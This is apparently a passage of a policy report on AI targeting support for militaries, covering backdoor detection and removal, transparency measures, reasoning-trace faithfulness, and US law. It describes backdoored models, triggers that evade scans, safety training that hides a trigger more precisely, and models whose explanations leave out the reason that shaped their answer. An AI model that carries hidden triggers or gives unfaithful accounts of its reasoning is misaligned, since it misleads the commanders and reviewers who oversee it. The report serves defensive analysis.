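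The defender in this test has the model's weights and knows which misbehaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model, and doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is a backdoor. A military buyer might be worse off, since customers who only rent access to a commercial model don't get the weights.

Hughes and colleagues first tried three gradient-based searches for a short text that would produce the misbehaviour. None recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

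A much simpler method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random words and word pieces to about 150 prompts, then ranked the additions by how often the model misbehaved. In the best cases the trigger stood out clearly. In one model with 8 billion parameters, it ranked first, producing the harmful behaviour 97 per cent of the time.

But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The test therefore shows whether a defender would recognise the trigger after thinking to try it. Even with this help, the trigger ranked first in only 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. In some of the misses, the backdoor barely worked. In others, the model was so easy to jailbreak that the trigger did not stand out, and in one of these it ranked 345th.

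A single-word search like this takes 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million runs of the model, which is feasible. Trying every ordered pair of those words would take about 86 billion runs. In the attack on one person, the trigger was any discussion of that person, so a defender who did not already suspect the name would not have known what to test. A backdoor triggered by the name of a particular base would pose the same difficulty.

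Hughes and colleagues found some indirect signs of tampering. Scores on a test of truthfulness moved by up to 10 percentage points in some backdoored models, while average scores on general ability hardly changed. But they measured this against clean models that had gone through the same training, which the defender in their scenario would not have. They also sensibly suggest treating a model as suspect if it is unusually easy to jailbreak, but a carelessly trained model could show the same weakness.

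Backdoors can also respond to more than their makers intended. One that the researchers had trained on various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97 per cent of the time. This makes a defender more likely to find a backdoor by chance, but also makes ordinary users more likely to trigger it by accident.

### Whether some backdoors are undetectable in principle

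Better search methods may not be enough to show that a model is free of backdoors. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, distinguishes two constructions in their proof.

One kind of backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker builds the check into the model, which misbehaves only when an input carries a valid signature. Testers who lack the key and can only run the model could try inputs for years without producing a valid signature, but someone who can read the weights might notice the added check.

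The backdoor in the other construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights. Training starts from random numbers, and the attacker replaces them with numbers that look random but contain the backdoor. The proof covers a fairly simple type of model. Kaneko also cites later work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind current language models. They did this so that even a defender with the weights could not trigger the backdoor.

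In October Kaneko argued that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot get this kind of protection. The argument concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers:

1. If poisoning works, the training process has turned a set of labelled examples into a model that recognises triggers.
2. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same process and get a recogniser about as accurate as the attacker's.
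3. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from those examples, it was also too hard for the poisoned model to learn.

So a defender can learn any trigger rule that poisoning can install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the first two rules in the table, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. Accuracy is the average of the share of triggers and the share of non-triggers classified correctly, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

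| Trigger rule | Backdoored model's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is high | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A calculation on all 16 numbers with secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| A particular sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A particular writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The second rule resembles a problem used in cryptography. The backdoored models fitted most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones, so both the attack and the defender's reconstruction failed.

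The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers. Kaneko's covers someone who can only add falsely labelled examples to the training data, while the 2022 proof covers someone who controls the training process or the weights, such as a dishonest supplier or an insider. Kaneko's argument also doesn't cover attacks that tailor the training inputs to a secret key, and it isn't clear that it covers the correctly labelled poisoned pictures that Han and colleagues tested.

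Kaneko's result is also of limited use to a buyer, because it requires examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and a buyer who has known triggers already knows that there is a backdoor. Kaneko says that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The result would help most after an incident, when investigators had some triggering inputs and wanted to block the rest.

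### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer could skip detection and treat every model as if it had a backdoor. TrojAI tested this in its last year and scored each attempt by its "fidelity":

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of ordinary performance kept)

A treatment that cut the attack success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and ordinary accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent would have a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best method for image classifiers scored at least 0.94. The top entry for language models scored 0.52, and the attacks still worked about two-thirds of the time on average.

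NIST could calculate these scores because it had the triggers. A buyer doesn't have them, so can't measure how often the attack still works after treatment. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which safety training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour better. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee the complete removal of a backdoor.

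Newer methods do better on language models. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor in the suspect model by training it to obey harmful requests that contain a made-up word. They then remove this backdoor by training the model to refuse the same requests. Different backdoors with the same aim seem to change a model's internal activity in similar ways, so removing the known one also weakens the unknown one. The table shows how often the unknown backdoor worked in a model with 8 billion parameters.

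| Unknown trigger | Before treatment | After ordinary training to refuse | After the dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| A particular sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 99 prompts, so 1 per cent is a single success. The treated model remained about as helpful as before, but another model in the study became somewhat less helpful.

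The defender has to know what the unknown backdoor is meant to do, because the treatment worked much less well when the dummy had a different aim. A buyer worried about a targeting assistant would have to guess whether the enemy wanted it to overlook launchers, misidentify allies or understate harm to civilians, and perhaps treat it for each. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the treatment against backdoors designed to survive it.

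Another approach is to delete the parts of the network that the backdoor uses. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting attack success rates by more than 95 per cent while intervening in only 0.1 per cent of the neurons. Careful selection seems essential. When Hughes and colleagues used cruder methods to remove 90 per cent of a model, a backdoor that made it write negatively became more effective, while the model's general ability fell to the level of guessing.

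### What a negative scan is worth

Passing an ordinary accuracy test hardly changes the odds that a model has a backdoor, because backdoored models pass about as often as clean ones. A good scanner is more useful because it should clear backdoored models much less often than clean ones. Suppose one model in 100 from a certain source has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean models. The scanner then clears 10 per cent of backdoored models and 90 per cent of clean ones, so a clear result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. The risk falls from one in 100 to about one in 900.

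The 90 per cent detection rate holds only for the kinds of backdoor the scanner was tested on. If half of the backdoors an enemy might use were of other kinds, and the scanner flagged those no more often than clean models, the risk of a backdoor after a clear scan would be about one in 180. If the enemy knew which scanner the buyer used and chose a backdoor that it misses, the risk would still be one in 100. A capable state would probably try this, and many of the methods are public.

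A flagged model isn't necessarily poisoned either. With the first set of numbers, only about one flagged model in 12 would have a backdoor. The buyer could still reject every flagged model if there were others to choose from.

After a clear scan, a commander can therefore believe that specialists looked for certain kinds of backdoor in a particular model and found none. How reassuring this is depends on which kinds they looked for, how often the scanner finds those kinds in models of similar size and design, and whether they had access to the model's weights. A commander who knows only that the model "passed" can't judge any of this. The result applies only to the version they scanned, so a replacement model needs a new scan.

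## Which kinds of transparency would reveal which errors

Scans can miss backdoors and tests can miss accidental faults, so some errors will reach users. Designers can make some of these errors visible by changing what the system records and displays, but how well each measure works depends on the fault. The example of the invented shed can involve four kinds of fault: a database entry that still lists a farmers' cooperative as vehicle storage, snow that was missing from the vision model's training images, a backdoor that responds to a pattern on the roof, and an inflatable launcher in the yard.

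### Showing where information came from

The easiest measure is probably to attach a source and dates to every record. Suppose an analyst typed an entry in 2018 from a 2017 photograph, and a reviewer confirmed the coordinates in 2024. In 2026, a screen that shows only "updated 2024" would make nine-year-old evidence look two years old. The record should show when the observation was made, when it was entered, and when each later check took place and what it covered.

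Staff can also turn age into a rough probability. If 3 per cent of buildings like the shed change use each year, which is an invented rate, the chance that a correct entry is still correct after *t* years is

P(still correct) = 0.97^t

After nine years it is about 76 per cent. Software has to keep the dates attached when it copies the classification into a summary or a strike list, because many readers will see the classification only there. The dates don't help if the entry was wrong from the start.

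A conflict alert matches the entry with other sources by location, sorts their descriptions into comparable categories, and flags the site if one source lists it as military and another as civilian. The cross-check against public maps that The Decoder described would be one example, and Maven has had a check for inconsistencies since Minab. The comparison runs automatically, so no reviewer has to suspect a change first, but it finds nothing if all the sources copied the same mistake.

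Designers can also link each claim in a written summary to the passage that supports it. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents such an interface for questions about academic papers. A reader of a targeting summary could click on "launchers present" and see the translated intercept, including the note "building uncertain". Links are less useful for finding omissions, because a passage that the summary left out has no link. To reveal those, the software would have to list the source passages that the summary didn't use. Someone also has to follow the links, and *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people inspect the underlying evidence while they work.

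### Showing how far to trust a model

To calibrate a model's confidence, developers group its test outputs by the confidence it displayed and count how many in each group were right. If only 130 of 200 detections marked 90 per cent were correct, the system should display 65 per cent for such cases. A common summary is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy:

average gap = sum over groups of (share of outputs in group) × |stated confidence − accuracy|

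Suppose half the outputs carry 90 per cent confidence and are right 65 per cent of the time, and the other half carry 60 per cent confidence and are right 55 per cent of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 5 = 15 percentage points.

A small average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can still mislead. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time in desert and 65 per cent in snow, it is right 80 per cent of the time over an equal mix. If it displays 80 per cent everywhere, the average gap is zero, but its stated confidence is 15 points too low in desert and 15 points too high in snow. A commander therefore needs to know where the developers measured the gap.

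The wording of a prediction also affects what its reader will question. Probasco and colleagues contrast a screen that gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising with one that says unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. The second version prompts a reader to ask how many cases there were and whether this one resembles them. A display can also show alternative labels with their scores, whereas a single label would conceal how close the scores were. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a system designed to guard a military camp shows the officer similar scores for "playing" and "running", and a lower but still substantial one for "digging".

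A warning that an input is unlike the training data addresses distribution shift directly. A vision model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and similar pictures usually get similar lists. The software can measure how far a new picture's list is from those of the training pictures, and warn the user if the distance is greater than it is for, say, 99 per cent of ordinary test images. Snow on the shed might well set off the warning, but a convincing inflatable launcher on a clear day probably wouldn't, because it looks like the launchers in the training data.

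Model and data documentation records where the training data came from, which conditions the testers covered, how often the model failed in each, and what changed between versions. It can reveal gaps in training or testing before anyone uses the model. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system trained on varied environments but validated only in temperate Europe. Such a system may do badly in the tropics, and a buyer could see the risk from a list of test sites. Documentation won't reveal a backdoor, but after an attack it would help investigators find other models built from the same data.

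Logs preserve what happened. A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change an old entry without leaving a trace. One method gives each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint(n) = H(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

H is a function whose result, the fingerprint, changes completely if the input changes at all. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. An insider could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, so another organisation should hold copies of recent fingerprints. The log could establish what the last reviewer of a target had on the screen, but not whether that information was true.

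### Explanation methods

Some methods are meant to show why a model gave its answer. For a picture, software can cover one small area at a time, run the model again and record how far the score falls. This produces a heat map of the areas that mattered most. If covering the roof pattern changes the label but covering the vehicle doesn't, the model is relying on the wrong feature. Scharf and colleagues used a related method to find the altered pixel in their radar images, calculating how much each pixel contributed to the model's answer. To catch the error, an analyst would have to examine a picture that contained the trigger and know that a roof pattern shouldn't matter.

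Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, can show which documents the model mentioned and how it appeared to weigh them.

Nobody seems to have tested all these measures against all four faults in a military system. The entries in the table are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Outdated record | Distribution shift | Backdoor | Spoofed input |
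|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and dates on each record | Yes | No | No | Only if the source looks doubtful |
| Conflict alerts | Yes, if another source is current | If another sensor disagrees | If another sensor or model disagrees | If the fake fools only one sensor |
| Calibrated confidence | No | If measured in those conditions | No | No |
| Warning of unfamiliar input | No | Often | Rarely | If the fake looks unusual |
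| Links to sources | Yes, if the source is dated and someone looks | If a person can read the image | If a person can read the image | Rarely, since the source is the fake |
| Model and data documentation | No | Yes, for gaps in testing | No, but helps trace related models | No |
| Tamper-evident logs | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards, if someone suspects it | Afterwards |
| Heat maps | No | Sometimes | If the trigger is in the picture | Rarely |
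| Reasoning traces | If they mention the date | Rarely | Unreliable | Rarely |

Outdated records are the easiest fault to expose, mostly through ordinary record-keeping. No measure reliably exposes a backdoor. The best chance of catching either a backdoor or a spoofed input is a second sensor or model that the enemy hasn't also fooled. A second model from another supplier may not be independent, since both suppliers could have started from the same public model.

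### One target record, shown twice

On a simple screen, the shed might appear like this:

**Site 4471. Rocket launcher storage. 91%. VALIDATED.**

The reader can't tell whether 91 per cent refers to the object in the yard, the match between the building and its database entry, or the military use of the site. "Validated" might mean that an analyst examined a new photograph, or only that someone filled in every field.

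A fuller version of the same record might contain this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classification | Military vehicle storage, based on a 2017 photograph |
| Last review | 2024; coordinates confirmed, no new image |
| Detection | "Launcher", in a drone image from yesterday, in snow |
| Confidence | 91% displayed; in snow tests, 32 of 50 such detections were right |
| Input warning | Image unlike training data |
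| Intercept | Refers to "the long building"; translator's note: "building uncertain" |
| Conflict | Commercial map has listed a farmers' cooperative since 2021 |
| Meaning of "validated" | Format and coordinates checked |

The outdated entry and the shift in conditions are now visible. A reviewer can also put rough numbers on the doubt. With the invented rate of change, a nine-year-old entry has odds of 0.76 to 0.24, or about 3.2 to 1, of still being right. Suppose the map's label is 20 times as likely if the site is civilian, and the uncertain detection is three times as likely if it is military:

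3.2 ÷ 20 × 3 ≈ 0.48

These odds give the site about a 32 per cent chance of being military. Different assumptions would change that figure, but the reviewer would have good reason to ask for a new photograph.

In a variation of this scenario, the weather is clear, no map shows the cooperative, and an enemy has painted a trigger on the roof, which makes the model label a farm trailer as a launcher. The detection is recent, the displayed confidence matches the model's test results for clear weather, and there is no conflict or input warning. The fuller record looks better than before, although the output is wrong. The main remaining protection is the link to the original image, which helps only if the reviewer opens the image and recognises a trailer.

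An inflatable decoy launcher may look real even in the original image. A heat sensor might detect that it has no warm engine, but the engine of a real launcher parked overnight would also be cold.

A backdoor that hides real launchers is even harder to notice, because the model raises no alarm and the system creates no record that could include dates or links. To find this fault, someone has to examine a sample of the images in which the model found nothing.

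### Whether reasoning traces reflect what a model relied on

Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon require suppliers to provide faithful, readable reasoning traces. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a trace is faithful if it reflects the information the model used to reach its answer. A faithful trace can still contain a mistake. For example, if a model relied on the 2017 entry and its trace mentions this, the conclusion may be wrong, but the reviewer can see why.

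The way developers train reasoning models gives a general reason to doubt that traces are faithful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how developers reward these models when a trace leads to a successful outcome. This reward doesn't directly require the trace to describe how the model reached its answer.

Researchers test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model follows it without mentioning it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently did so. A staff officer could accidentally give such a hint by asking a system to "confirm" that the shed holds launchers. The review also cites evidence that traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs the written steps to solve the problem. A trace may therefore be more informative for a long supply calculation than for a judgement the model could make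 without writing out steps.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model's internal activity indicated its answer with when the answer appeared in its reasoning trace. The two often differed across nine open-weight models and seven sets of reasoning problems. Most often, the model kept producing reasoning after its answer had apparently settled. This text can look like careful deliberation to a reviewer, even though it no longer affects the result. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the method may miss some of what a model represents internally.

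In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 50 questions, such as a request for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted text into the models' reasoning traces that gave a reason to leave out an item that normally appeared, such as Einstein. The reason was either extreme, such as hatred of humans, or fairly plausible, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. They then asked the models why the item was missing.

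| Model | Item still listed: extreme / plausible reason | Later explanation gave the inserted reason: extreme / plausible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

Without the inserted text, the item appeared more than 99 per cent of the time. The trace therefore strongly affected the answer, but the later explanation usually left out the reason and gave another, such as a wish to cover different fields. Hao and colleagues defined disclosure strictly, so they treat these rates as lower bounds.

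This is consistent with the finding that traces can continue after the answer has settled, because text can change an answer at one point in a trace and have little effect at another. Commands should store the original trace. In this experiment, anyone who read it would have found the inserted reason, but someone who asked the model afterwards would usually have got a different account.

The study used lists of famous scientists, which are very different from targeting decisions, and the researchers inserted the reasons themselves. They also had to exclude closed commercial models, whose full traces aren't public. A military buyer might negotiate better access, but would have to do so before relying on traces as a safeguard.

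### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it changes decisions that would otherwise be wrong. A reviewer who agrees with everything will accept all the correct outputs, so experiments need to measure separately how often people reject the wrong ones.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave 131 students a task designed with advice from Australian defence staff. In each of 200 missions, the students chose between two uncrewed vehicles after software recommended one. The recommendations were right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed which conditions the software had considered and how they affected each vehicle. With this information, the students chose more accurately and quickly and felt less burdened.

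Some students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. On average, this did not help. When the software was only "somewhat" confident, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pilots often automatically disagreed with low-confidence advice about ice on their aircraft.

Showing users more about how a system works can also make them rely on it more in general. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy but also made people depend more on the automation. If the automation's advice is usually right, greater dependence can raise average accuracy even though people miss more of its errors.

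In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors in the display itself. They gave 142 students a similar task in which the software sometimes overlooked or miscalculated a condition. The students made better and faster choices when the screen showed a recommendation, but they were worse at judging whether the displayed information was accurate. A targeting staff could have reviewers assess a building before they see the system's label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes methods, including "cognitive forcing", that encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves. Decisions may then be slower and less accurate overall, as the students' were in missions they completed without a recommendation.

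*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which written explanations helped with one kind of task but not another. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and stayed at about 49 per cent when they then saw an explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

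The other two experiments compared groups of 20 people and used AI answers that were right 60 per cent of the time. "Errors corrected" is the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected and replaced with the right one.

| What people saw | Visual puzzles: errors corrected | Verbal logic: errors corrected | Verbal logic: total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | – | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 16.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
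| Answer and probabilities | 37.5% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The differences in error correction on the visual puzzles narrowly missed statistical significance. On verbal logic, AI explanations clearly gave the best accuracy, ahead of explanations by human experts (55.5 per cent), probably because readers could check each step against the text of the question. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the visual puzzles and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the logic questions, so a better model may account for part of the difference between the two tasks.

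If explanations help because people can check them, one that cites a 2017 photograph as evidence that a site is military could help a reviewer who can open the photograph. A fluent account of why a blurred shape is a launcher might only make the reviewer more confident. Even in the best condition, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

Probabilities may be more useful for deciding which cases need attention. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5 per cent if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. People who saw the probabilities scored 60.5 per cent. The calculation was done afterwards on the same group's answers, so the method needs a new test. A targeting staff could use the same idea to spend more time reviewing cases where the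 top two probabilities are close, without automatically approving the rest.

Showing an AI's sources and contradictions seems to protect users from wrong answers better than showing explanations alone. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Another experiment in the same review, with 400 people, tested a constantly displayed disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced excessive reliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the advice.

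### What it costs to show more

Suppose 30 per cent of 1,000 target records produce alerts, and each alert takes ten minutes to resolve. Resolving them all takes 50 hours, or five hours if ten reviews run at once. If a command allows only one hour, its reviewers will probably learn to dismiss alerts. Overload isn't inevitable, since students in the vehicle task worked faster with more information, but their display summarised a small problem with two options.

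A display can show only exceptions and let reviewers open the rest, or it can let operators choose which information they see, an option that *Adaptable Automation Transparency* examines. Either way, it needs separate labels for "no conflict found" and "not checked", because a blank space could mean either. Commanders also can't wait until every doubt is gone. Probasco and colleagues recall Colin Powell's rule that a decision needs at least 40 per cent of the relevant information but often comes too late if the commander waits for more than 70 per cent.

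Even when a source is classified, a screen can often describe the evidence without identifying the source. A commander could learn a good deal from "one human source, second-hand, eleven months old." If even that is too revealing, a reviewer with the right clearance can check the source and record the result. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that states could agree on validation standards without disclosing sensitive details, and test their systems with their own staff. Outsiders would still have to trust each government's results. Probasco and colleagues recommend publishing at least some incident reports, which could help other armed forces avoid the same failures.

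Trade secrets affect some measures more than others. A buyer can date its records, keep logs and test a model on its own images without learning how the seller built the model. The buyer needs the seller's cooperation to document the training data, and may need it for warnings about unfamiliar inputs. A contract could require that these details be shared with a small government test team under confidentiality rules. It would have to cover the companies that supply models to a platform as well as the company that sells the platform.

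Disclosure can also help attackers, as it did when they knew the thresholds of the document filter ShieldRAG. Maven is so widely used that such details may not stay secret even if only users can see them. Users mostly need the warning, and only testers need the exact threshold.

An enemy could also exploit conflict alerts by labelling a missile base as a school on a public map. Provenance helps, because a label that appeared last week deserves less weight than years of photographs showing a playground. But reviewers would still have to spend time on each false conflict, and might start to ignore genuine ones.

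### Experience and limits on use

Sceptics would prioritise other measures over transparency. Wood wants people to learn a system's behaviour through long, supervised experience, and points out that giving users an explanation they can tell is wrong may damage trust more than giving them none. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prioritise real-world performance over interpretability, which they say lacks good standards for complex models.

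Limits on use, such as a rule against relying on the detector alone in snow, can protect people even when nobody knows why the system fails. A rule that a different sensor must confirm every detection would also limit the damage from some backdoors. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system, and Probasco and colleagues add that commanders should be able to withdraw permission as conditions change. Armed forces already control weapons in a similar way.

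This approach still requires a good deal of transparency, though it could do without heat maps and perhaps without reasoning traces. A user can see that it is snowing, but may not know that a type of trailer was missing from the training data. To apply a limit, users therefore need documentation of what the testers covered and, ideally, a warning when an input falls outside it. They also need to know when a supplier has changed the model and whether earlier outputs were right, or they can't learn from experience. Wood's handlers would need more access than most buyers get, because they would take part in the training.

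A display could make the uncertainty in plans and predictions visible, as Pfaff asks, by listing the assumptions behind them, such as an intact bridge or an enemy who stays in place. Staff would then know which news should make them reconsider the plan or prediction.

Wood also notes that a dog's mistake is usually limited to one situation, while an AI system's mistake may point to a wider failing. If one unit's detector mistakes a certain trailer for a launcher, every unit with the same version may have the problem. Probasco and colleagues propose giving each unit an AI safety officer to document such incidents and pass on warnings from elsewhere.

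## What law and military policy require

Armed forces could adopt most of these measures voluntarily, but few rules oblige them to. The law of war requires an attacker to check the target. It has much less on testing the software that proposed the target, and it doesn't require anyone to publish that software's error rate. US law has begun to require tests of decision-support systems, though the main deadlines fall in 2027 and later.

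### Checking a target when nobody can inspect the output

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions against harming civilians. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but an ICRC study cited by Human Rights Watch lists these duties as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

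"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Staff who have ten minutes and a recent photograph of the shed can hardly claim that they had no feasible way to look at the photograph, but a Patriot crew with one minute and one screen could argue that there was nothing else to check.

These duties concern the target, so a commander can meet them without understanding the model. Even if nobody can explain why the software labelled the shed a launcher store, an analyst can examine the photograph, ask for a new one or find out who rents the building. If the output is the only evidence, or the other sources copied it, the commander has to find an independent source, wait, or leave the target alone. Under Article 52, a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is presumed civilian in case of doubt. This rule doesn't help when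 an error is hidden, because nobody has a reason to doubt that the building is a military target.

Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. The less a system shows about its errors, the more likely it is that everyone who relied on it acted reasonably, so a fatal mistake may break no rule. Commanders have a harder time pleading ignorance if the system displayed a warning.

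Human Rights Watch would close this gap by looking at the earlier decision to use the system. It argues that the law forbids methods whose effects an attacker can't foresee, which would imply a duty to test the system. A government could reply that the software only supplies information, as a map or an informant does, and that the duty is to check the information.

### Why Directive 3000.09 stops at the weapon

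The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and expressly excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but the directive does not regulate software such as Maven that helps the operator select them, because that software is not itself a weapon system. A cruise missile could therefore meet every standard in the directive and still be sent to the coordinates of a school.

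For the weapons it covers, the directive requires much of what Maven's critics want. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and retest them after changes. Technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to the algorithms can require another review. A similar rule for decision support might have forced a review when Maven's language models changed in 2026.

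In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for all its AI, including decision-support systems. The principles, which the directive reprints, call for auditable methods and data sources and for testing throughout a system's life. But they neither name an official who must approve a system nor set an error rate that would disqualify it.

The boundary is also getting harder to draw. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses AI agents that plan and test several steps of an operation, then propose courses of action to a commander. The directive's categories describe individual weapons, so it is unclear where these agents fit.

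### Section 1533 and the 2026 defence act

Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual defence policy law enacted on 18 December 2025, covers the Pentagon's AI models generally, not only weapons. The defence secretary must set up a team to assess models and develop a department-wide framework, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. Lawfare adds that the framework must include testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles.

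According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the team was due by June 2026 and the framework is due by June 2027. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and brief Congress, and the team ends by 2030, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Maven therefore helped choose targets in Iran about 15 months before the standards for assessing it were due.

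Two features may limit what the assessments reveal. AGORA mentions a briefing to Congress but no public report, so outsiders might never see an error rate. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the team, and the officer's own office also promotes Maven, so the team is less independent than DOT&E.

Section 1512 of the act gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for its AI, and called for a report by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must address data poisoning, Legis1 reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbied for another provision, on procurement. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* predicts that the provision will give sellers a commercial reason to protect their training data.

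According to Lawfare, Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track the efficacy, safety and lawfulness of its AI. This should cover Maven's vision models, because the geospatial agency that runs them belongs to the intelligence community. It may be the closest current law comes to requiring agencies to measure how well AI performs during operations, although an agency can only track efficacy if it finds out what was actually in the buildings the models identified.

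### Policy since June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It orders agencies to adopt AI faster and also requires testing. Officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods, which are to be published "where appropriate". The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No updated version appears to be public, so it isn't known whether the Pentagon has extended the directive to decision support.

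One clause that bears directly on poisoning requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on. A contract can forbid a supplier from changing a model without permission, but it can't guarantee that nobody planted a backdoor earlier, because no available scan can rule one out. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but its published text contains no requirement to report incidents.

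*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's commitments to civil liberties "lip service". Nguyen and Horowitz are more favourable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change and approves of holding commanders responsible, but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, notes that the memorandum brings testing inside the national security agencies, whereas the Biden approach sent frontier models to a civilian standards body. Nguyen wants Congress to write the testing and accountability rules into law.

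In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence act that included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Covered systems would have to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records could settle disputes like the one over whether Maven played any part in the 2024 strike in Iraq.

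The draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the systems work as expected in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon's budget request that year cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee had sections on deploying AI models rapidly and on updating policy for "autonomous and artificial intelligence-enabled systems", a phrase broad enough to include Maven. Both drafts were committee texts, and their provisions could change before a final act, as such provisions often do.

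### International talks

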